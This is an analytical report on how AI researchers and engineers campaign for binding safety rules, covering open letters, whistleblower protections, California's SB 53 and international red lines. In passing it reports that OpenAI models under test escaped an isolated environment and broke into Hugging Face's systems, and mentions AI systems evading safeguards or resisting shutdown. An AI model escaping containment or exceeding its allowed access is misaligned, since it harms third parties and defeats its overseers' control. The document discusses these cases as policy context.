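# Organised advocacy by AI researchers and engineers for binding safety regulation

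## What AI practitioners can demand, and how they can press for it

AI practitioners are the researchers and engineers who build, test or study AI systems, whether or not they work for a company that develops them. Since the 2010s, groups of practitioners have tried to influence how companies and governments handle AI's dangers. They have signed open letters, disclosed risks to regulators and the press, worked through professional bodies, campaigned for unions and resigned in public. Some want more safety research or better conduct from their employers, while others want legally binding rules.

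The central question for this advocacy is whether the people who build AI can obtain safety rules that their employers cannot drop. The question is most pressing at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, because much of their restraint rests on voluntary commitments, which they can withdraw without legal penalty. A binding rule is one that someone other than the company can enforce, through a fine, a court order, a licence or a contract claim. The United States had few such rules for frontier AI in late 2026. The lawyer Tam, in *United States*, describes a federal government that has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, while bills in Congress to require audits and incident reports have not passed. The binding duties come from the states. California's took effect in January 2026, New York's take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly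 independent audits from 2028.

### From a statement to an enforced law

A campaign can end in any of five outcomes, which run from the easiest for a company to ignore to the hardest.

1. A public statement. A thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking the US government for regulation in July 2026, as Washenko reported in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026).
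2. A company promise. Anthropic undertook to admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, a step that its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes as voluntary and unilateral.
3. A collective agreement, which is a negotiated contract between a union and an employer. Yale University's agreement with its clerical and technical unions has a section on technological change, and Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026) reports the unions' claim that Yale broke it by introducing an AI tool without 90 days' notice.
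4. A statute. California's SB 53, which according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* took effect on 1 January 2026, obliges large frontier developers to publish a safety framework.
5. An enforced statute. California's suit against OpenAI, which Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) covers, comes close.

The demands on this scale differ in who has the power to enforce them. Nobody can enforce a letter, and only the company that made a promise can enforce it. The November 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that this is a problem even for well-meaning executives, because rivals and the public have little reason to believe executives whom nobody inside the company can hold to their word.

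A collective agreement gives a union some of the power, though how much depends on the country's courts and the agreement's wording. The Yale staff use AI tools but do not build them, and their clause covers jobs and notice, not model safety. Even notice can be hard to win. In Ontario, a union asked for warning of hospitals' "anticipated" use of AI. Global News' *Ontario public-sector unions push province for workplace AI safeguards* reports that an arbitration board refused because it considered the existing contract language sufficient and the duty too onerous.

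A statute gives the power to the state, which may or may not use it. The California case concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The claims the Los Angeles Times describes rest on public nuisance and a general ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, so they test ordinary business law. A court has yet to decide the case.

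The scale measures how binding a rule is, not how much it requires. A statute that only requires a company to publish a document may restrain the company less than a strict promise that it keeps.

### Two sources of influence

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, reviewed six years of protest by AI researchers and technology workers, most prominently against autonomous weapons and military contracts. Some of the protests worked, Belfield argued, because practitioners had expertise that governments rely on and labour that employers cannot easily replace, both of which most campaigners lack.

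He based the first on the idea of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who agree on what causes what, what counts as evidence, and which policy they want. Nuclear strategists formed such a network before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These networks persuade best when the issue is uncertain and prominent, when the experts can reach decision-makers and understand them, when the field has respected data and the experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions, when the policy process is still at an early or technical stage, and when the experts are credible and more united than their opponents.

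Several of these conditions weaken over time. Belfield expected novelty to fade, the terms of debate to harden and the subject to become partisan, so that the opportunity for influence would shrink but not disappear. Events have partly confirmed this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll which found that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on the choice of more than half of voters in that month's elections. Legislators who have campaigned on a position have less need for a neutral expert to help them form one. Experts may also be divided, which would let officials choose between their recommendations or follow none of them. When Amodei proposed slowing frontier development by law in November 2026, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that some safety experts thought the plan too weak to stop the most dangerous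 advances, and that some members of Congress wanted an outright ban on superintelligent systems.

The second source is bargaining power, which Belfield defines as the ability to impose losses on the other side if it doesn't agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Here too he lists five conditions: what the company sells, how bargaining is structured, how the company produces, the state of the labour market, and the workers' commitment to acting together. Most of these favoured AI staff in 2020. Their employers could not run with only a few staff, and sold services that needed constant upkeep, often to a public that could take offence. The staff also seemed willing to leave. A small British survey that he cites found that 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers generally.

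The structure of bargaining was the exception, because few technology workers had unions and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say in public even after they left. Belfield also worried about the growing supply of qualified people. Estimates of their number already ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, universities were training more, and a larger workforce that had not met at the same small conferences might feel less solidarity. He thought rising demand might offset the rising supply, and judging by pay, it seems to have done so for top researchers. Astral Codex Ten says a good researcher is worth tens of millions of dollars.

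Belfield did not consider that machines might replace researchers. Frontier developers now pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. An Astral Codex Ten essay warns that this could begin to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027, and that they may never have as much leverage again. The essay is a call to act quickly, so its timetable deserves some caution. But its underlying argument is hard to fault, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer if software can do the strikers' work.

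Expertise gives practitioners influence over governments, which can pass statutes, while scarce labour gives them influence over employers, which can make promises and sign agreements but cannot legislate. Belfield's appendix on "veto players", those whose consent any change requires, helps explain why this difference matters. If enough staff refuse to build a weapon, they can preserve the status quo, but staff who want a new law need a change that a legislature can block by doing nothing. Labour pressure can still lead to a law indirectly, if workers get their employer to lobby for it. Belfield points to a precedent in gay and transgender rights, where employee groups at American companies drove much of management's public advocacy.

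### Why a company might want to be bound

Practitioners at frontier developers get their pay, and often much of their wealth, from the firms they want regulated. Holders of Anthropic's staff options had $119 billion in paper gains at the end of September 2026, according to a company figure cited in VCCircle's *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. On its face this is a conflict of interest, because practitioners may lose money if a rule they push for slows the company, or if they resign to demand such a rule.

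*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, argues that companies may underinvest in safety even when each would prefer that all of them invested more. Each fears that a less careful rival will get ahead. The paper presents this as a game between two companies, each of which either restrains itself or races. The table shows illustrative payoffs for the game, with company A's first in each cell and company B's second.

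| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best when both restrain. If both race, neither gains an advantage and both end up with riskier systems. A company that restrains alone gets the worst result, since it loses the market and still faces the risks its rival creates.

Suppose A thinks that B will show restraint with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* exceeds *p* + 2, which means *p* must be above two-thirds. A company that is 60 per cent sure its rival will show restraint will therefore race, even though it would prefer that neither did.

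A law that fines any company 1 for racing lowers the value of racing to *p* + 1, so A needs to be only one-third sure that B will hold back. With a fine above 2, A does better by holding back whatever B does. Deterrence depends on the expected fine, so a penalty of 10 that the state imposes one time in ten deters a company about as much as a certain penalty of 1. This is why an enforced statute ranks higher on the scale than a statute alone.

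Game theorists call the game in the table a Stag Hunt. A believable promise can solve it, because a company that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each company gains by racing whether or not the other keeps its promise. Promises then fail, but a fine above 2 still works. Much of the case for binding rules therefore depends on how much a company gains by getting ahead alone, which Askell and colleagues leave open. They analyse cases where the first mover has at least a moderate advantage, and acknowledge that AI may not offer one.

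The model also leaves out that real companies meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, that they can be partly careful, and that they have motives besides profit. Amodei claims that companies can compete to be safer. Anthropic asks recruits who chose it for a safety practice to tell the firms they turned down, and he says those firms then take an interest in the practice. This is labour-market leverage without a union, though the account comes from the company that benefits. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also reports that Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to improve its successors, while Anthropic plans to try 14 days on its own, which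 fits the table better.

Managers may want a common rule for the same reason as their staff. Vice presidents at Meta and Google backed the employees' letter of July 2026, according to WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called on 30 November for tighter rules, as Grande reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (2026). A statute also spares companies the antitrust risk of a private pact, which the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino advise on in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026).

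Employers and employees will still disagree on some clauses. A company gains from a common rule only up to the level of caution it would choose if its rivals matched it, and staff who think the danger is greater will want more. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), for example, safety advocates said that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company agreed to revise it. A rule also helps little if it leaves out a competitor. Askell and colleagues warned that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so a national law may lead countries to compete for them instead of making development safer.

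### Four tests of a campaign

A petition can be compared with a union drive or a resignation by asking four questions. The first is whether practitioners demanded a binding rule. In many appeals, practitioners ask a company to behave better, or ask "governments" to act without saying what an official should be able to compel. Practitioners who ask for a promise and get one have succeeded on their own terms, but their employer can still drop the promise.

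To judge whether a law meets their demands, practitioners have to compare the two clause by clause, checking which duties survived, which companies they cover, and who can bring a case. The law's title is a poor guide. California's SB 53 is binding, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it before it passed.

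A binding rule also has to last, because lawmakers can later weaken or override it. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a notice-based law that, a privacy group said, dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal law can also displace state law, which is called preemption. One bill before Congress would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

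The hardest question is whether the outcome would probably have happened anyway. When a law follows a letter, that is weak evidence that the letter caused it, since letters tend to appear when a subject is already in the news. The same law could result from an accident such as the Hugging Face attack, an election, or an employer that wanted the rule for its own reasons. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which drew on advice from academics and industry experts whom the governor had convened. Some of those experts may count as practitioners, but they were giving advice on request, not organising to demand something.

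Stronger evidence of practitioners' influence would be a provision that only they asked for, or a legislator's account of what changed a vote. It would also help to find a similar bill that failed in an otherwise similar place where practitioners stayed silent. Such evidence is seldom complete, and influence will usually be a matter of degree. Practitioners may deserve credit for a law's timing, or for one of its clauses, even if the law would have passed without them.

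## The field-wide open letters of 2023 and 2025

People from across the AI field signed four open letters between March 2023 and October 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, organised the first and the last. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, wrote the second. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a policy organisation, managed the third.

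| Letter | Demand | Addressed to | Did it ask for law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Giant AI Experiments, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI labs first, then governments | Yes, but a legal moratorium only as a fallback |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Nobody in particular | No |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement on prohibitions by the end of 2026 | Governments | Yes |
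| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition on superintelligence until two conditions hold | Nobody in particular | By implication |

### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The institute also wanted developers to help policymakers create new regulators and introduce watermarking, audits, liability for harm, and tracking of the most capable systems and large pools of computing power.

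The letter did not define "more powerful". Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested limiting the computation used in a training run, which most researchers considered a good proxy for power. According to the FAQs, FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign.

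The letter now has 31,810 signatures, but this is a poor measure of support among practitioners, since members of the public could sign and some early entries were malicious fakes. FLI's early tally included over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors but gave no figure for staff at AI developers. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* mentions engineers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among the signatories. Fortune (2023) names two heads of developers who signed, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Neither company was close to training a model beyond GPT-4, so a pause would have affected them little. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, earlier the same month.

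No lab paused, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley did not heed the call. FLI had reasoned that the labs would like to pause but feared their competitors, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure, as in the Stag Hunt described earlier. But the letter was written and signed mostly by outsiders, so it gave OpenAI little new reason to expect Google to hold back.

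### The statement on extinction

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which has no technical content. Its single sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

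The statement imposed no obligations. The Center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears and to show them how many others felt the same. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on a discussion forum, expressed the hope that the subject would become more acceptable in public debate.

AI developers are much better represented on the Center's list. Of the first 50 signatories, 20 worked at companies that develop AI, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI, but 18 of those 20 were founders, executives or vice-presidents. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, while Meta's executives did not. The list therefore shows that many employers accepted the danger in principle, but it provides little evidence of what their staff wanted, or of whether any employer would accept a law that slowed it down.

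### What governments did next

The extinction statement had the most visible effect on official speeches. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her State of the Union address in September 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it on 26 October, a week before he hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

It is harder to show that the statement caused the summit. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement appeared, which suggests a link. But he had already met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May and discussed existential threats with them. Those three men then signed the statement, so he had heard much the same message from them before it appeared. The summit produced a non-binding declaration by 28 countries and the European Union that advanced AI could do catastrophic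 harm, and a non-binding agreement by some companies to let governments test new models.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 legally required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to inform the federal government and share their safety test results. FLI had asked for tracking of highly capable systems and of computing power, and the order provided some of both, but it cites neither letter. The White House had met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 4 May, before the extinction statement, and in July seven developers had promised to test their models before release. The order made those promises partly binding. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, so anything the letters contributed to it was in force for less than fifteen months.

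The case that the pause letter influenced the EU's AI Act is stronger. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act published a reply to the letter. They disagreed with some of its more alarmist statements but accepted its core message, that powerful AI needed political attention, and promised rules tailored to such models. The final Act, which negotiators agreed in December 2023, places duties on developers of general-purpose models. The duties are stricter for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine them.

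The member states had already extended their draft to general-purpose AI in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release and more than three months before the letter, so the letter cannot be the reason the Act covers such systems. The thresholds and stricter duties were late additions. The letter may have helped make the duties stricter, since lawmakers responsible for the text responded to it by name, though ChatGPT's popularity would have pushed them in the same direction.

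FLI also claims that UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, used the letter to urge countries to act faster on its AI ethics principles. Those principles date from 2021 and are a recommendation, so the letter would have influenced how quickly countries took voluntary steps.

### Why people signed, and why others objected

Many signatories of the pause letter did not expect a pause. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed early signatories for *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few interviewees feared that AI would soon destroy humanity. Many were more worried about the speed of commercial competition and signed to draw attention to it. The sample was small and limited to early signatories who agreed to talk, so it cannot represent all of the more than 30,000 people who signed. The interviews do suggest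 that it is too harsh to judge the letter by whether a pause followed, at least by the signatories' own standards. They did get the attention they wanted, though attention does not guarantee legislation.

The pause letter's first citation is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two of their co-authors on that paper responded within days, objecting that the letter focused on hypothetical future systems while companies were already doing harm through exploited labour, bias and the spread of synthetic text. They wanted regulators to require transparency and hold companies accountable for what they had built.

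FLI replied that the two concerns are compatible, and pointed to its support for the EU AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, similarly urged governments in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* to address existential risk while also dealing with misinformation and malicious use. The reply is more convincing for the pause letter, whose proposals for audits, watermarks and liability would also help with present harms, than for the extinction statement, which mentions only extinction. Still, there is little sign in the laws of 2023 and 2024 that governments traded one concern for the other. Biden's order had sections on civil rights, consumers and workers, and most of the EU Act deals with ordinary uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing.

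A second objection was that the warnings advertised the product, since customers and investors could conclude that software capable of ending civilisation must be very powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised this suspicion on the day the extinction statement came out. It is a weak explanation for academics such as Bengio and Russell, who signed both letters and had no model to sell. It is harder to dismiss for company heads, who signed the text that committed them to nothing but not the one that would have stopped their work. However, a chief executive who sincerely feared the technology but did not trust competitors to pause would have done the same. How the companies responded when legislators proposed specific duties is therefore better evidence of their motives than the signatures alone.

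In July 2023 the BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, published an opposing open letter that called AI a force for good and not an existential threat to humanity. The BCS organised the letter to counter what it saw as exaggerated talk of doom, and more than 1,300 people signed it. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said the signatures showed that the British technology community did not believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords".

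The counter-letter's signatories also wanted regulation. They asked for professional and technical standards, a code of conduct and properly funded regulators, which are close to some items on FLI's list. The two sides disagreed about how severe the harm from AI could be, and therefore about which systems needed the strictest rules. Even so, a public split makes it harder to meet one of Belfield's conditions for expert influence, that the experts be more united than their opponents. A minister who preferred to do nothing about extreme risks could now cite practitioners in support. Sunak did not use the split to justify inaction, and the Bletchley summit went ahead in November.

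### Red lines and a prohibition

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". By then the organisers had stopped asking companies to restrain themselves. A red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The organisers propose three levels of enforcement: a treaty to set common rules and keep companies from moving to laxer countries, national regulators to license and audit advanced systems and penalise violations, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify compliance.

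The campaign gives examples of red lines, such as bans on giving AI control of nuclear launches, on systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation, and on systems that nobody can shut down once human control is lost. It does not endorse any specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This makes the call easy to sign, but it also postpones the hardest work, because a developer can support red lines in general and later dispute the one that would restrict its own model.

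According to an article on the OECD's AI website, more than 200 individuals and 50 organisations had signed by the launch, and the campaign now claims over 300 and 90. Of the 65 people it features by name, four came from leading Western laboratories: Wojciech Zaremba and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton of Anthropic. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. Some signatories were politicians who had been drafting binding AI rules before the call existed, including Brando Benifei, who had steered the EU Act through the European Parliament, and Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind his state's AI safety legislation. Their support therefore does not show that the call influenced them.

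A month later FLI published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. A prohibition implies law, but the statement does not specify a legislature, deadline or penalty, or who would decide whether scientists agreed.

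Few of the 2025 letter's most publicised signatories were AI practitioners. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) opens with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (AFP, 2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day. FLI's pages have since shown totals of 71,390 and 134,015, apparently at different dates, and the lower figure includes 5,000 from another group's petition.

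Such a coalition relies more on its size and political range than on expertise, which may suit a subject that has become an election issue. Some members of Congress now want a ban on superintelligent systems, which the statement called for, but there is no evidence that they got the idea from it. Employees of AI companies did not sign in comparable numbers until July 2026, when they had a letter of their own.

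### The deadline of December 2026

The Red Lines call set governments a deadline of the end of 2026, but its organisers' detailed plan, even if it fully succeeded, would only have started treaty talks by then. They hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February, and that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would define clear and verifiable ones in July. By December, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would launch them.

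Governments are very likely to miss the deadline. The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July, where António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, appealed for worldwide controls. It next meets in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. On 24 November Guterres was still asking the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted a global framework within a year, or by late 2027.

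The idea has nevertheless gained official support. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later 22 political leaders endorsed a statement asking companies for mandatory testing and asking UN members to explore an institution that could set and verify standards. The statement is not binding and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). On 9 November several countries and developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined a Paris declaration on AI safety and security (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

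It is unclear how much the campaign contributed to the leaders' September statement. Its organisers describe six workshops with officials from governments including Canada, Singapore, Britain, India and Japan. The leaders of Canada and Singapore endorsed the statement, but those of Britain, India and Japan were absent from the initial list described in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Attendance at a workshop was therefore a poor predictor of who would sign. The leaders themselves cited recent cases of AI systems evading safeguards and entering real-world systems, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. The organisers' account of progress also needs some care, because it lists Pope Francis among the leaders who have backed binding international limits, although he died five months before the launch.

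The main obstacle is opposition from the United States. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The next day Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the Security Council for international safety standards. Amodei also proposed agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, which would amount to a red line. At the same meeting, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*). The heads of two leading American developers were therefore asking for more international regulation than their government would accept.

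Such talks can move slowly. States have discussed autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's example red lines, at the UN for more than a decade. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), they agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years on a possible accord without committing to binding limits, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

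The Red Lines organisers respond that willing countries can go ahead without the others. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 came from a coalition of smaller powers and campaigners, and the largest military powers stayed out. But many countries used landmines, while a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable AI models. A treaty without the American and Chinese governments could still restrict what those companies sell in member countries, but it could not stop them from training a dangerous model at home.

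## The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter and whistleblower law

Many people inside AI companies were not free to criticise them, unlike most signatories of the 2023 and 2025 letters. In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, which would forbid them to criticise the company for life. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that the clause would have stopped former staff from criticising OpenAI even on the basis of publicly known facts.

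Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the clauses. This removed the immediate threat to former staff, but Bullock and Arnold note that the law had not changed, so any frontier developer could still offer similar terms.

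### What the signatories asked for

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

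The signatories asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff take their concerns to those bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
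4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the most demanding for companies, but the signatories limited it. They accepted that staff should try an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, before going public.

All four principles are voluntary commitments, even though the letter argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that nobody can rely on all of them to share what they know. Still, a written release from a non-disparagement clause is worth more than most company promises, because a former employee could probably rely on it in court.

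OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and had recently formed a safety committee whose members included Sam Altman, according to The Decoder. Both were internal, so neither gave staff the protected route to regulators and independent experts that they had asked for.

### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws bar employers from retaliating against workers who report specified dangers or violations. Most American statutes covering private companies protect only reports of violations. California's general whistleblower law, for instance, protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the information they report discloses a breach of the law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The letter's signatories objected that many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated, so there was no breach to report.

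Bullock and Arnold illustrate the problem with an invented case. A company's routine tests show that its new model can be manipulated into planning and carrying out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, publicly misstates the test results and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a criminal law broad enough to apply after a disaster, but until then it is unclear whether the company has done anything illegal. An employee who reports the results to a government agency therefore cannot be sure that the law would protect her job.

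Legislators have already protected some other workers who report dangers without identifying a violation. Federal civil servants can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and railway workers can report hazardous conditions. According to Sayidali and colleagues, state laws generally protect only reports of violations, but New York's is an exception. They also argue that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe for a danger to count as substantial and specific.

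Companies have a legitimate interest in limiting whistleblower laws. If any claim of danger excused any disclosure, a resentful employee could hand trade secrets to a competitor. Legislators can deal with this by restricting who may receive a report, and American drafters have mostly protected reports to officials and managers but not to journalists.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

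In July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained under existing law to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements broke SEC Rule 21F-17. The rule forbids anyone from impeding reports to the SEC of possible securities violations, and it applies to the wording of a contract even if the employer never enforces it. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive the financial rewards the law offers informants. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures.

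Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012. But the SEC's scheme enforces securities law, and a model can be dangerous without anyone having misled an investor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies from retaliation, has a similar limit. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, it may cover AI staff if their report concerns securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. In Bullock and Arnold's example, a report about the false statements on testing might qualify if the company were listed, but a report about the danger alone would not.

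The complaint also reached Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa with a long record on whistleblower law. He wrote to Altman in August 2024 to ask about the agreements and introduced a bill in May 2025.

### What the newer laws cover

The table compares that bill with California's statute and the main European rules.

| Law | Who it covers | Which disclosures | To whom | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
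| SB 53, California, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers or colleagues with power to act | Court orders and legal fees |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, federal bill, not enacted | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |
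| EU Whistleblower Directive, for AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and some others | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer or authorities, and the public in limited cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| Employment Rights Act 1996, Britain | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, or dangers to health and safety, where disclosure is in the public interest | Employer or regulators, and others under stricter conditions | Compensation from an employment tribunal |

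SB 53, the only American law in the table that is in force, defines covered employees narrowly. Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws* notes that the definition includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

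The draft that the Judiciary Committee analysed in April 2025 protected employees whether or not they worked on risk, but it set the casualty threshold at 100 people. By September lawmakers had cut the threshold to 50 but excluded most of the workforce. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that opponents had strongly objected to early versions of the protections. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office would not name the people involved, so it is unclear who secured the narrower wording.

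SB 53 partly provides the anonymous process that the 2024 signatories wanted. Large frontier developers must set up an internal channel for covered employees to report anonymously. According to the National Law Review, the company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and give its officers and directors regular summaries. But the company runs this channel, and the statute does not require a route to an independent organisation.

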